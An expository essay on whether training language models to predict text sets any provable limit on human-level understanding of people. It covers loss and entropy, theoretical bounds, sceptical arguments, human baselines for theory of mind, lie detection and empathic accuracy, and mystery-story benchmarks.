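# Limits on what language models can learn, and whether any of them rules out human-level understanding of people

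## How language models are trained and what would count as a limit

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. The large models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude get most of their knowledge by learning to predict what comes next in trillions of words of books, web pages and computer code. Nobody writes rules of grammar or facts about the world into them. They learned what they know about people mostly because it improved their predictions.

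Philosophers and computer scientists have long argued that machines of this general kind must fall short of human minds somewhere, and a few of their arguments include proofs. One area where they may fall short is social modelling, which means inferring what people believe, want, feel and intend, and predicting what they will say and do. Theory can help show whether anything rules out human-level social modelling in a language model. Even if no proof rules it out, we would still need tests to tell whether a model has already reached that level, and could only forecast whether one will.

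### Tokens, probabilities and loss

A model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, it outputs a next-token distribution, which assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, with the probabilities adding up to 1. Developers start by setting the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to random values. They then feed in real text and check how much probability the model gave to each actual next token. An automatic procedure called backpropagation adjusts the parameters to make the real text slightly more probable.

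The score in this exercise is the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and lower is better. Suppose a story begins "When Tom asked about the letter, Maria" and the next three tokens are "looked", "away" and a full stop. A model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.25 and 0.5. The negative logarithms are 1.61, 1.39 and 0.69, which add up to 3.69, so the loss is 1.23 nats per token. Another model, whose parameters reflected something about how people behave when they are hiding a letter, might give "looked" a probability of 0.4. If its other two probabilities were the same, its loss would be 1.00 nats per token.

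Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. The model with a loss of 1.23 has a perplexity of 3.4, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 3.4 equally likely tokens at every step.

Loss also measures compression. Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that, with logarithms to base 2, the total loss on a text is the minimum number of bits needed to store it for someone who has the same model. Practical coding methods come within a couple of bits of that minimum on long texts. Maria's three tokens would take 5.3 bits. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, treats prediction and compression as equivalent and proposes the loss as a shared measure for the whole industry. But loss is awkward to compare across companies. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't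 Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that scores depend on the data and on how a developer splits text into tokens. They also depend on the test text. Cotra and Denain (2026) note in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI measured its published figures on held-out material from its own codebase. A low loss on program code is little direct evidence of how well a model understands Maria.

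### From single tokens to whole documents

Predicting one token at a time sounds short-sighted. Statistically it isn't, because of the chain rule of probability, by which the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

For Maria's three tokens, the product is 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.025, and the negative logarithm of 0.025 is 3.69, the same total as before. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, state that in general the loss times the length of the document equals the average negative logarithm of the probability of the entire document, so minimising the loss also minimises that average. A perfect next-token predictor would also be a perfect model of complete stories, arguments and conversations, and drawing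 tokens from it one at a time would produce whole documents with the right frequencies.

Document probabilities can also be converted back into next-word probabilities. The probability that "looked" comes next is the total probability of all documents that begin with the story so far plus "looked", divided by the total probability of all documents that begin with the story so far. These sums have exponentially many terms, and the equivalence ignores the effort of computing them, so it stops being useful in practice.

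Cao and Vempala illustrate the gap with the prompt "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A program that can compose the document in any order can easily pick two primes, multiply them, and write down the product followed by the factors. A next-token predictor starts from the product and has to factor it. Cryptographers commonly assume that factoring large numbers of this kind is infeasible. If so, the output of any efficient next-token model eventually differs almost completely from the real documents as the numbers grow, with a statistical distance of at least 0.99 on a scale where 1 means no overlap.

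So next-token prediction has a limit if the assumption about factoring holds. But people can't finish that sentence either, and a limit matters to the comparison with humans only if it lies below what humans can do.

### Entropy and divergence

Even a perfect predictor would have a loss above zero, because the text so far does not fully determine what comes next. Cao and Vempala give the exact split. Write *p* for the distribution that the documents come from, *q* for the model, and *n* for the length of a document:

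n × loss(q) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the text, the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the true probabilities. D(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from the model's probabilities differing from the true ones. It is never negative, and is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones.

If a text source continues "The coin came up" with "heads" half the time and "tails" the other half, the entropy of that next token is 0.69 nats, and no amount of training removes it. A model that gives "heads" a probability of 0.9 and "tails" 0.1 has an expected loss of 1.20 nats, of which 0.51 is divergence that training can remove.

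The entropy floor depends on the text and what precedes it. A human reader guessing Maria's next move from the same page faces the same floor, so on its own it can't distinguish people from machines. The comparison changes when people have more to go on than a page, such as a face or a tone of voice, as they often do. Nobody knows the true distribution of human writing, so nobody can calculate its entropy exactly, and fitted scaling formulas only estimate it. A reported loss therefore doesn't show how much of it is floor and how much is left to learn.

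Cao and Vempala consider a yes-or-no test that looks at a text so far and the next *k* tokens, and tries to tell the model's continuations from real ones. The test's advantage is the difference in how often it answers yes to each, averaged over positions. This advantage is at most √(*kd*/2), where *d* is the divergence per token in nats. If the model is 0.02 nats per token above the floor, the advantage is at most 10 percentage points for a test of one token, 32 for ten tokens and 71 for fifty, so the guarantee weakens as the test looks at more tokens. The loss is also an average over all tokens, so a model could be very close to the floor and still lack a particular skill. If working out a character's mistaken belief matters for one token in ten thousand, and failing to do so adds 2 nats to the loss there, the overall loss rises by only 0.0002 nats per token.

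Their main theorem is more encouraging. It concerns recurrent neural networks, an older design that reads text in order and carries a working memory forward. If a test of limited size could reliably tell a network's output from real text, one could build the test into the network and use it to make the continuations it flags less likely. This would lower the loss by at least the square of the test's advantage divided by 4*k*, where *k* is the window size. So if a modest increase in the network's size can no longer lower the loss by that much, no such test exists. Training doesn't require finding the test or knowing what it detects. The required network size grows only polynomially with *k* and doesn't depend on the length of the document.

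The theorem has large caveats. Its proof assumes that training finds the network with the lowest loss and doesn't establish how many documents that takes, and the resulting network's running time can grow exponentially with *k*. Still, the theorem refutes the simple objection that predicting one token at a time can't teach structure that spans many tokens.

### Transformers and chain of thought

Today's large models are mostly transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a number of layers that the designers fix in advance. In every layer, attention lets each position take in information from earlier positions, with weights that depend on the positions' contents. A small network then transforms the result at each position. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability distribution over the next token. The model can use only the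 text inside its context window, which holds a limited number of tokens. Because the number of layers is fixed, the model takes the same number of sequential steps to produce the next token whether the question is trivial or very hard.

Chain of thought loosens this restriction. The model writes intermediate text and reads it back before it answers. Each token of that text gives the model another pass through all its layers, and the text stores partial results. A transformer that provably can't solve a problem in a single pass might therefore still solve it in five hundred. Developers also train models to use chain of thought well. ARC Prize, an organisation that runs tests of machine reasoning, described OpenAI's o1 as applying chain of thought both during training and when answering.

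A language model's loss and perplexity measure how well it predicts the next token of someone else's text, not what it can work out when it has time to write out its reasoning. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI reports that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity.

### Base models and the models people use

A base model has had only next-token training, and hardly anyone talks to one. Before release, developers train the model further on example instructions with good answers and on people's ratings of its replies. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that the pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning,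 the stage at which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code.

Models with similar pretraining loss can differ widely in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 scored only 137 on the same index despite a clearly lower loss than o3 (0.876, against roughly 0.90), according to 极客慢生活 (2026) in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, show a similar pattern. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that reasoning models with equally good base models still improved over time at 52% of the pace of the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. These are general capability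 scores, so they don't show how much of the gain, if any, was in understanding people.

A limit that comes from a base model's architecture, such as its number of layers, also applies to the further-trained version, because further training doesn't change the architecture. A limit that comes from the information in ordinary text doesn't necessarily carry over, because ratings and rewards add information that the text may lack, such as what a person finds tactless in a reply.

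### Five kinds of sceptical argument

Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that treating next-token prediction as a limit in itself confuses the process that shaped a system with what goes on inside it. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a sum isn't thinking about either. The comparison shows that a narrow training task doesn't imply a narrow mind, though it doesn't establish that a model has any particular ability.

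A bound is a stricter claim, a proof that no system of a given kind can do better than a stated level at a stated task. To rule out human-level social modelling, a bound would have to apply to the systems people actually build, including their chain of thought and further training, and set a level below the human one. Many proofs of difficulty are worst-case results, which show that some instance is hard but not whether everyday instances are. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) surveys the theory of language models and finds it badly behind the engineering, so the absence of a bound may only mean that nobody has proved one yet.

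In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) sorts sceptics' arguments by the obstacle they allege. The task he considers is human-level language generation, which is broader than social modelling, so a proof that it is impossible might depend on a part of the task that has nothing to do with people.

Some arguments claim that the task is uncomputable, meaning that no algorithm could do it, however long it ran. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The physicist Roger Penrose argued from this theorem that human thought is not the kind of process an ordinary computer can carry out.

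Others claim that the task is intractable, meaning that an algorithm exists but would take impossibly long. The philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed to the frame problem, which is how to work out which of one's beliefs an event leaves unchanged. If Maria moves the letter, its location changes and the day of the week doesn't, but checking every belief against every event is infeasible in general. Guerzhoy classes this as "may be intractable" because people don't solve the general problem exactly either. He separates such hedged claims from definite ones because a definite claim needs a proof.

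A task may also be unlearnable from feasible data, meaning that a suitable program exists and runs fast enough, but training would not find it from any realistic amount of text. Guerzhoy interprets the AI researcher Yann LeCun's view as a claim of this kind. LeCun holds that human-level language requires a world model, an internal model of how things behave, and that language models lack one.

An argument from capacity is that no amount of training could make the model represent the required program. Guerzhoy's example is "stochastic parrots", a phrase from Emily Bender and colleagues, which he takes as an analogy between language models and n-gram models. An n-gram model predicts each word from a fixed window of preceding words, and it provably can't add two arbitrary integers, because long enough numbers don't fit in that window. The proof is correct, but the analogy is doubtful. Guerzhoy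 thinks it fits a language model early in its training and fits less and less as training and data grow.

Finally, some hold that the task is not a computation. Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot, in principle, learn meaning. Guerzhoy calls this a category-error argument and finds it hard to state mathematically.

Arguments from intractability and unlearnability usually assume, without proof, that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that solving some problems is far harder than checking their solutions. Guerzhoy suspects that this begs the question. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language, so anyone who thinks that no physical process could tractably do so must either give up P ≠ NP or believe that something exponentially unlikely happened. This is a good reply to claims about physical processes in general, but it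 helps much less with claims about training on text, because evolution took billions of years and took place across a whole planet.

Guerzhoy finds that a surprisingly large number of these arguments are about learnability, including some that look like claims of impossibility. Universal approximation theorems suggest that large enough neural networks can represent a very wide range of mechanisms, so when someone objects that a language model lacks some mechanism, the dispute is usually over whether training would find it. For example, in 2020 Bender and Koller observed that GPT-2 couldn't complete "Three plus five equals" and argued that the problem was beyond any model trained on text alone. GPT-3, a larger model with the same kind of training, could do it.

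## What human-level social modelling means

Human-level accuracy in social modelling has to be measured, and on several kinds of task it is surprisingly low. Nearly every adult can complete "three plus five equals" correctly, but people often misjudge each other, and sometimes nobody could have judged correctly from what there was to see and hear.

### The parts of social modelling

Suppose Maria has moved Tom's letter from a drawer to her coat pocket. Someone who realises that Tom still thinks it is in the drawer has attributed a belief to him. Nesting puts one mental state inside another, as in "Maria thinks that Tom knows she took it". Reading emotion and intention means judging whether Maria looks away because she is ashamed or because she heard a noise, and whether she plans to give the letter back. Prediction can concern a single act, such as whether Maria will confess tonight, or a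 population, such as what share of people in her position would confess. In live interaction with Maria, Tom needs most of these abilities at once. He has to choose his next question while making sense of her last answer, and each question changes what she believes about him.

Someone can be good at one of these and poor at another. *Misunderstanding What Others Think, Believe, Feel, and Want*, by the psychologist Nicholas Epley, describes experiments in which members of a group predicted how the others would rate them on traits such as intelligence and friendliness. People had a fair idea of what the others thought of them in general, but almost no idea which members thought what. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.55 with the group's average rating, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, but only 0.13 with individual members' ratings.

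Theory of mind is the part of social modelling that attributes mental states to others, including beliefs one knows to be false. Researchers use the term both for an ability and for a particular way of exercising it. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, attribute much of the disagreement over whether language models "have" theory of mind to this ambiguity. They distinguish matching people's answers from matching the computation that produces them. For example, a machine that looks up products in a stored table gives the same answers as someone who multiplies, but arrives at them differently.

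Psychologists don't agree on what computation people use to understand each other. People may hold a theory of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, and work backwards from an action to the beliefs and desires behind it. They may imagine themselves in the other person's place, or infer mental states directly from visible features.

The question here is how well a system can do, so the relevant standard is whether its answers match people's across the range of situations that people handle. Passing one test is not enough, as an example from Hu and colleagues shows. Psychologists test self-recognition by putting a red dot on an animal's or a child's forehead and watching whether they touch the dot when they see a mirror. An engineer could make a robot pass this test without recognising anything, by programming it to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot.

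### The false-belief story

The best-known test of theory of mind is a short story about two girls. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The person taking the test has to say where Sally will look for her marble when she comes back.

Sally will look in the basket, because she didn't see the marble being moved. The move is essential to the test because if the marble had stayed in the basket, a child could answer correctly by saying where it was, without thinking about Sally. Experimenters also ask where the marble really is, to check that the child followed the story.

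*Preschoolers represent others' false beliefs about emotions* (Smith-Flores, 2021) reports that five-year-olds typically answer correctly, as do some four-year-olds, while three-year-olds say Sally will look in the box. Younger children succeed when the task involves less language and doesn't require an explicit prediction. Some experiments that measure where or how long infants look have found signs of success at 15 months.

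These results make it harder to say what the spoken version measures. Phillips (2015) notes in *A Second Look at Automatic Theory of Mind* that success on it is related to executive function and inhibitory control, which is roughly the ability to hold back a tempting response. A three-year-old who says "the box" might not understand that Sally's belief differs from the facts, or might understand this but blurt out the marble's true location anyway. The story is trivial for adults, and a system that passes it has matched a five-year-old on one task.

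### Beliefs inside beliefs

Nesting beliefs inside one another makes the test harder. Children can usually handle "I think that you think that he thinks" at around six or seven, according to *Towards a computational model for higher orders of Theory of Mind*. How many levels adults can handle is disputed.

In *The ease and extent of recursive mindreading, across implicit and explicit tasks* (2015), O'Grady, Kliesch and colleagues showed 66 Edinburgh students four filmed stories, some acted out and some read by a narrator. After each story, the students chose which of two short scenes fitted it. One fourth-level question was whether Stephen knows that Elaine knows that Bernard thinks she doesn't know him well enough to go out with him. The students could follow at least seven levels of nested mental states, and Jones, Trott and Bergen later replicated the result with a stricter measure.

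In *Is Recursive "Mindreading" Really an Exception to Limitations on Recursive Thinking?*, Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023) doubt that such tasks measure what they are meant to. They took a nine-level question from an earlier study and worked out what someone would answer after following only part of the chain. Of the 16 possible shortcuts, 14 led to the correct answer, so a participant who lost track early would probably still have scored a point. They found similar problems in more than half the questions in that study and in O'Grady's.

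They then wrote stories in which the characters' perspectives differed more, so that shortcuts would more often produce mistakes. With five levels of nesting, participants got 80% right on the old tasks and 17% on the new ones. In a second experiment, participants scored 15% on the new tasks without a bonus and 45% with large bonuses, unlimited time and help with a strategy.

The arithmetic of nesting makes the low scores believable. With A people, L possible contents for a belief and R levels of nesting, Wilson and colleagues count the combinations at the deepest level as

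AL × (AL − L)^(R − 1)

The number of possible combinations of beliefs about other people's beliefs grows quickly with each level of nesting. In a game of hide-and-seek with two players and two hiding places, there are 4 combinations at the first level and 64 at the fifth. With three people and two possible contents for their beliefs, nine levels give 393,216. People are unlikely to go through all of these. In economic games, where anticipating the other players earns money, they mostly reason one or two levels deep.

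Part of the disagreement is about which task is closer to real life. O'Grady's group argues that people evolved to follow social events, and found hints that nested mental states are easier to follow when actors play them out than when a narrator describes them. On the present evidence, adults handle two levels comfortably and find five hard, at least in written tests.

### Telling lies from truths

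Lie detection has the advantage that the experimenter knows the right answer. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying. In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 statements by 16 strangers. The statements usually lasted under a minute, and most studies showed them on video with sound. Normally half the statements were lies, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

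The judges were right 54% of the time on average. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, because they tended to believe what they heard. The best group averaged 73% and the worst 31%, with half of all groups between 50% and 58%. Bond and DePaulo point out that this small advantage over guessing is consistent, and larger than many well-known effects in social psychology. It is still of little use for deciding whether a particular stranger is lying.

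In a follow-up analysis that Science News reported in *Lie defectives*, Bond and DePaulo checked whether the average hides a few gifted people who do much better. The best individual scores were about 75%, no higher than luck alone would produce among so many people, and experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones.

In *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) tested whether people detect lies poorly because they rely on the wrong cues or because there are few good cues to rely on. A machine that judged better could fix the first problem, but no judge, human or machine, can do well on a clip that contains almost no sign of the lie. Research on the cues gives the second explanation a lot of support. Of 158 behaviours studied, most had no relation to lying, and the rest were generally only weak signs of it.

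The 54% figure applies to brief encounters with strangers. Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the two people already knew each other and studies that gave judges training or aids such as polygraph records. Outside the laboratory, someone who suspects a lie can ask another question, check the facts or wait.

### Guessing thoughts and feelings

The psychologist William Ickes developed a way to measure how well people follow someone's thoughts during a conversation, an ability he calls empathic accuracy. Two people talk while a camera records them. Afterwards each watches the recording and writes down what they themselves were thinking or feeling at particular moments. Each then tries to guess what the other wrote. Trained raters give each guess points for its similarity to the other person's report, and the score is the percentage of available points earned.

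Strangers average about 20%, and close friends and married couples up to 35%, according to Ickes's figures in Epley. In an interview with Bye (2011), Ickes put the baseline at about 5% and said that scores seem to have an upper limit of around 60%. But *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples* (Hinnekens, Vanhee and colleagues, 2016) reports on 155 couples who scored no better than Ickes's strangers. They had been together for 12 years on average and were filmed for 11 minutes as they discussed a problem in their relationship. They scored about 20% for each other's thoughts and 21% for feelings. Arguments may be unusually hard to follow, and earlier research suggests that partners sometimes avoid noticing thoughts that would hurt the relationship.

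The most useful experiment for a comparison with language models varied what people could see and hear. *Sources of Accuracy in the Empathic Accuracy Paradigm* (Hall and Schmid Mast, 2007) presented 16 short excerpts from conversations between students in different forms. Under the standard instructions, people who watched the full video earned 28% of the points, as did people who only heard the sound. People who read a transcript earned 19%, and those who watched the video in silence earned 13%. The researchers also shuffled some participants' answers so that they no longer matched the questions, which gave a baseline of 6%. People scored well above this baseline from words alone, and tone of voice added a good deal more.

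Low scores on this task reflect more than a lack of skill, and a perfect score may be impossible for anyone. Accuracy is higher when the person being judged is saying aloud what they are thinking. Hodges and Kezer (2021) call this transparency in *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words*, and it depends on the speaker at that moment, not the listener. The answer key is also imperfect, because only the person who had a thought can report it, and Hall and Schmid Mast acknowledge that someone who watches a recording of themselves may partly reconstruct what they were thinking.

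Some of the accuracy comes from general knowledge. Hodges and Kezer asked 326 white American students to guess the thoughts of men from the Middle East during filmed interviews. Students who drew on stereotypes did better, though the researchers had expected them to do worse. This may be because the stereotypes were less negative than the researchers expected. Knowing what people in a given position tend to think helps in guessing what one of them is thinking, provided the generalisation is roughly true.

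People overestimate how well they understand each other. Epley and his colleagues gave couples 20 statements, including one about preferring a quiet evening at home to a party. One partner rated each statement on a seven-point scale and the other predicted the ratings. Random guessing would get 2.85 exactly right. On average, the predictors got 4.9 right and believed they had got 12.6. Anyone who sets the standard for machines by intuition is likely to set it well above what people can do.

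### Predicting what becomes of people

Predicting someone's life years ahead is even harder. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 research teams tried to predict six outcomes for American families when a child was 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the results. The teams had 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. They also had the outcomes for half of the families to train their models on.

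The organisers scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every family the average. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means that the typical (root-mean-square) error is only 11% smaller than it would be if every family were given the average. A simple statistical model using four variables chosen by an expert did almost as well as the best entries.

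Most of the teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the truth, which suggests that the teams had found much the same limited signal. The entries were statistical models, many using machine learning, so their scores show how little any team could extract from an unusually detailed file, rather than how well people predict unaided.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, went back to 40 of the families to find out why. They split the expected squared error into two parts. Write Y for the outcome, X for everything recorded about the child, and f(X) for the prediction:

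E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

The first term on the right is the variation among people whose records are identical. No learning method can reduce it, because nothing in the records distinguishes those people. The second term is the error in estimating the average for people with a given record, which better methods or more data can reduce. This split closely resembles the one between the entropy of a text and a language model's divergence from the true probabilities.

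The interviews gave examples of the irreducible error. Bella's father died after the last variables had been collected, her mother became depressed, and Bella's grades collapsed. Charles spent one term attending an online school from the basement, where he played video games. His grade average that term was 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, against a prediction of 3.15, and it recovered once his mother made him work upstairs. Hennessey had answered in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available, but the two fought physically and her mother sometimes threw her out.

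Forty interviews can't establish how much of the total error was irreducible. With so many variables and so few families, the teams must also have missed patterns that a larger sample would have revealed. But nobody, however skilled, could have foreseen the death of Bella's father from the age-nine file.

This is much less of a problem for predictions about populations, because chance events in individual lives partly cancel out. A forecaster can be nearly right about how many families will face eviction while having little idea which ones.

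### What a bound has to show

A reasonable standard for each part of social modelling is what ordinary adults achieve on real material when they are trying, since Wilson's bonuses show how much effort can matter. There is no single human score, so a comparison also has to make clear what information the model and the people each have. On Hall and Schmid Mast's excerpts, a model that scored 19% from a transcript would equal people who read the transcript but fall short of people who could hear the voices.

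Suppose a bound says that every system in some class scores at most *b* on some set of situations, where people score *h*. It rules out human-level performance only if it meets three conditions:

1. The class includes the systems people actually use, with their chain of thought and their training after next-token prediction.
2. The situations are ones that arise in actual human behaviour, in realistic proportions, and not just some worst case.
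3. The ceiling is below what people achieve, so that *b* < *h*.

Many interesting theorems would fail at least one of these. A proof that a transformer can't track a long chain of beliefs in one pass through its layers wouldn't apply to a model that first writes the chain out. A proof that some puzzles about nested beliefs take impossibly long to solve might depend on puzzles with dozens of characters, which rarely come up in conversation. And if someone proved that no machine could correctly sort more than 60% of one-minute clips of strangers into lies and truths, that limit would still be above the human average of 54%.

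A bound could meet all three conditions for one ability but not for the others. For example, it might rule out matching a human listener at recognizing tone of voice without limiting how well a model can predict the way populations respond.

### The argument from the brain

Human beings are finite physical systems, and they come to understand one another after a finite amount of experience. Any proof that no finite system can acquire this skill from finite experience must therefore contain a mistake or concern a harder task than the one people perform.

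The argument is sound, and it is strongest against claims that the task needs unlimited data or time, because a child has neither. It concerns only human-level performance, so people's failure to detect lies or foresee evictions doesn't weaken it. But it shows that a computer program could do the task only if whatever the brain does is computable. Most researchers in the field take this for granted, though Penrose denies it.

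It is unclear how much of theory of mind children learn from experience. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) describes it as a lifelong process of learning from varied interaction. Others think that much of it is innate. An article at Minds Online describes studies in which infants as young as six months appear to understand false beliefs, long before they could have learned much from conversation. Cognition and Culture's *Why reading minds is not like reading words* contrasts mindreading with literacy. Writing is about 5,000 years old and has to be taught, whereas no one has found a population of healthy adults who can't ascribe beliefs and desires.

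The infant studies can be interpreted in other ways, and an ability can be universal because everyone has the experience needed to learn it. But if the nativists are even partly right, a child's first years are only the last stage of a learning process that began with evolution and drew on the experience of countless ancestors. The brain would still prove that a finite system can have the skill, but not that a system starting from nothing could learn it from one lifetime's worth of data.

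A base model starts from random parameters and learns from text alone, by gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment that lowers the loss). A child sees faces, hears voices, and can say something and see how people respond. One of the main theories holds that people understand others partly by imagining themselves in the same position. If that is right, having a human mind gives a child much of what it needs to understand people, which a network lacks at the start.

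So the brain's example doesn't show whether text contains enough information about people, or whether gradient descent would find a good model of them if it did. Cuzzolin infers from the human case that any machine trained once and then left alone is more or less doomed to fail at theory of mind, because people keep learning throughout their lives. That doesn't follow, because people gather experience one day at a time, while a training corpus can contain the records of millions of lives, and a model can still take in new facts about a particular person from the current conversation.

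## The argument that completing stories requires a model of people

The best-known argument that training on text teaches a network about people came from Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI. In March 2023, the day after the release of GPT-4, he recorded a conversation with Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA. He wanted to explain why a network that predicts the next word better also understands more. NVIDIA summarised the conversation in *AI Opener* (2023).

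According to the transcript in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), Sutskever asked Huang to imagine a detective novel with a complicated plot, many characters and unclear clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together to reveal the culprit, and the next word is the culprit's name. Sutskever argued that as a network gets better at predicting such words, its understanding of the text keeps increasing. Huang said that to get the name right, the network would have to work out the characters' strengths, weaknesses and intentions. A few minutes earlier, Sutskever had made the broader claim that text is a "projection of the world". On this view, a network that compresses text well learns some representation of the process that produced it, including people's hopes, motivations and interactions.

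*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, part of the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replaces the detective with a physics professor. A student asks a question, the professor thinks in silence and then answers, and only the question and the answer end up on the internet. To predict the answer accurately, a model has to predict how the professor will understand the question, what the professor knows, and how the professor will apply that knowledge. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a model that can do this for an answer it has never seen must be able to reason about physics at least as well as the professor.

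Because the answer is new, the model can't have memorised it. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* argues that predicting what someone will write can be harder than writing it, so the conclusion may even be too modest. But both examples describe what a model would need to predict certain words very well, and neither shows that training produces a model that predicts them that well.

Applied to understanding people, the argument needs five premises:

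1. What happens in stories depends on what the characters believe, want and feel.
2. So a predictor that tracks these mental states can predict some tokens better than one that doesn't.
3. Predicting those tokens better lowers the loss by enough for training to respond.
4. Training finds a way to track the mental states, and doesn't settle for something that works nearly as well.
5. What training finds deserves to be called a model of people.

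### Clues, conventions and memorised plots

Most stories depend on what their characters believe and want. For example, Maria hides Tom's letter because she doesn't want him to read it, and Tom looks in the drawer because he doesn't know she has moved it. But authors imagine their characters' minds, so a model trained only on fiction would learn how writers think people behave. Some plots also depend on physical evidence. In Arthur Conan Doyle's "A Case of Identity", Sherlock Holmes catches James Windibank partly through the defects of his typewriter.

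Even where a character's mind decides what happens, a model may be able to predict the text without tracking that mind. Suppose a novel has ten suspects. A blind guess gives the right name a probability of 0.1, for a loss of 2.30 nats on that token. A model that has learned the conventions of the genre might rule out half of the suspects, which raises the probability to 0.2 and lowers the loss by 0.69 nats, to 1.61. A model that has solved the case and gives the right name a probability of 0.9 lowers the loss by another 1.50, to 0.11. A shortcut removes the reward for tracking mental states only in the cases it gets right, but Wilson and colleagues found with their questions about nested beliefs that it can get many of them right.

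Remembering the ending is an even easier way to complete a story. Gupta (2025), in *WHODUNIT*, turned Sutskever's example into a benchmark, using mystery novels and short stories from Project Gutenberg, a free online library of out-of-copyright books. GPT-4-turbo named the right culprit 83.5% of the time, GPT-4o 82.7%, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini 74.1%. The models had probably seen these stories in training, along with study notes that give away the endings, so Gupta also changed the characters' names. Accuracy dropped noticeably when characters in the same story swapped names. It was higher when they had names from the Harry Potter books or the names of film stars. That suggests the models weren't just recalling a name that goes with a title, but they could still have recognised a famous plot under any names.

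These scores are weak evidence about prediction in any case. According to *WORTH Benchmark* (2026), models in WHODUNIT are given the full text before they name the culprit, so the text may already include the detective's explanation. Most mystery-story benchmarks also score only the final answer, without requiring models to identify the sentences that support it, so it is hard to tell a deduction from a lucky guess.

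*Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) put models in a position more like the detective's. It adapted a board game in which players see the evidence one piece at a time and answer questions about the case in their own words, and compared the models' answers with people's. Over nine months of 2025, the models rose from the bottom quarter of the human group to about the top 5%. Two years earlier, GPT-4 had solved fewer than 40% of the puzzles in another mystery benchmark, well below what people managed, according to a review in *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (2025).

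About half of the improvement that Leelawat and Griffin measured was a jump that came with reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to use chain of thought. Next-token prediction therefore can't explain all of the improvement. The cases were also only 1,900 to 4,000 words long, and the models did worse on the longer ones.

### Predicting the next three pages

In *Can language models predict the next twist in a story?*, Ted Underwood, a professor of information sciences and English, ran an experiment closer to the task language models are trained on, because the model had to predict events it hadn't read yet. He went through novels about 900 words at a time. At each step he gave GPT-3.5 a recap of the story and a new passage, and asked it to summarise the passage and predict what would happen next. He then converted the prediction and the model's own summary of the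 following passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measured the distance between them. Comparing summaries keeps style out of the measurement, since a model might fail to predict Jane Austen's next sentence only because it is bad at imitating Regency prose.

Underwood also made predictions himself, for 51 passages from two novels he had never read. His predictions tended to go wrong in the same places as the model's, with a correlation of 0.41. Some of this correlation may reflect a difference between the two books, since he found that some stories are easier to predict than others for both people and models. The comparison also included only one human reader.

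He checked for memorisation, which would have made the results meaningless. Other researchers had found that GPT-4 remembers many books in detail, so he used GPT-3.5, which remembers fewer. He found no evidence across 25 novels that the model predicted events better in books where it could fill in missing character names.

*The Hound of the Baskervilles* first appeared in a magazine, and the model's predictions were further off at the ends of instalments than at other chapter breaks. One would expect prediction to be hard at these points, since the first instalment ends with the news that the footprints near the body were a gigantic hound's. But Underwood calls the novel a cherry-picked example, and he didn't find the pattern in all seven serialised novels he examined.

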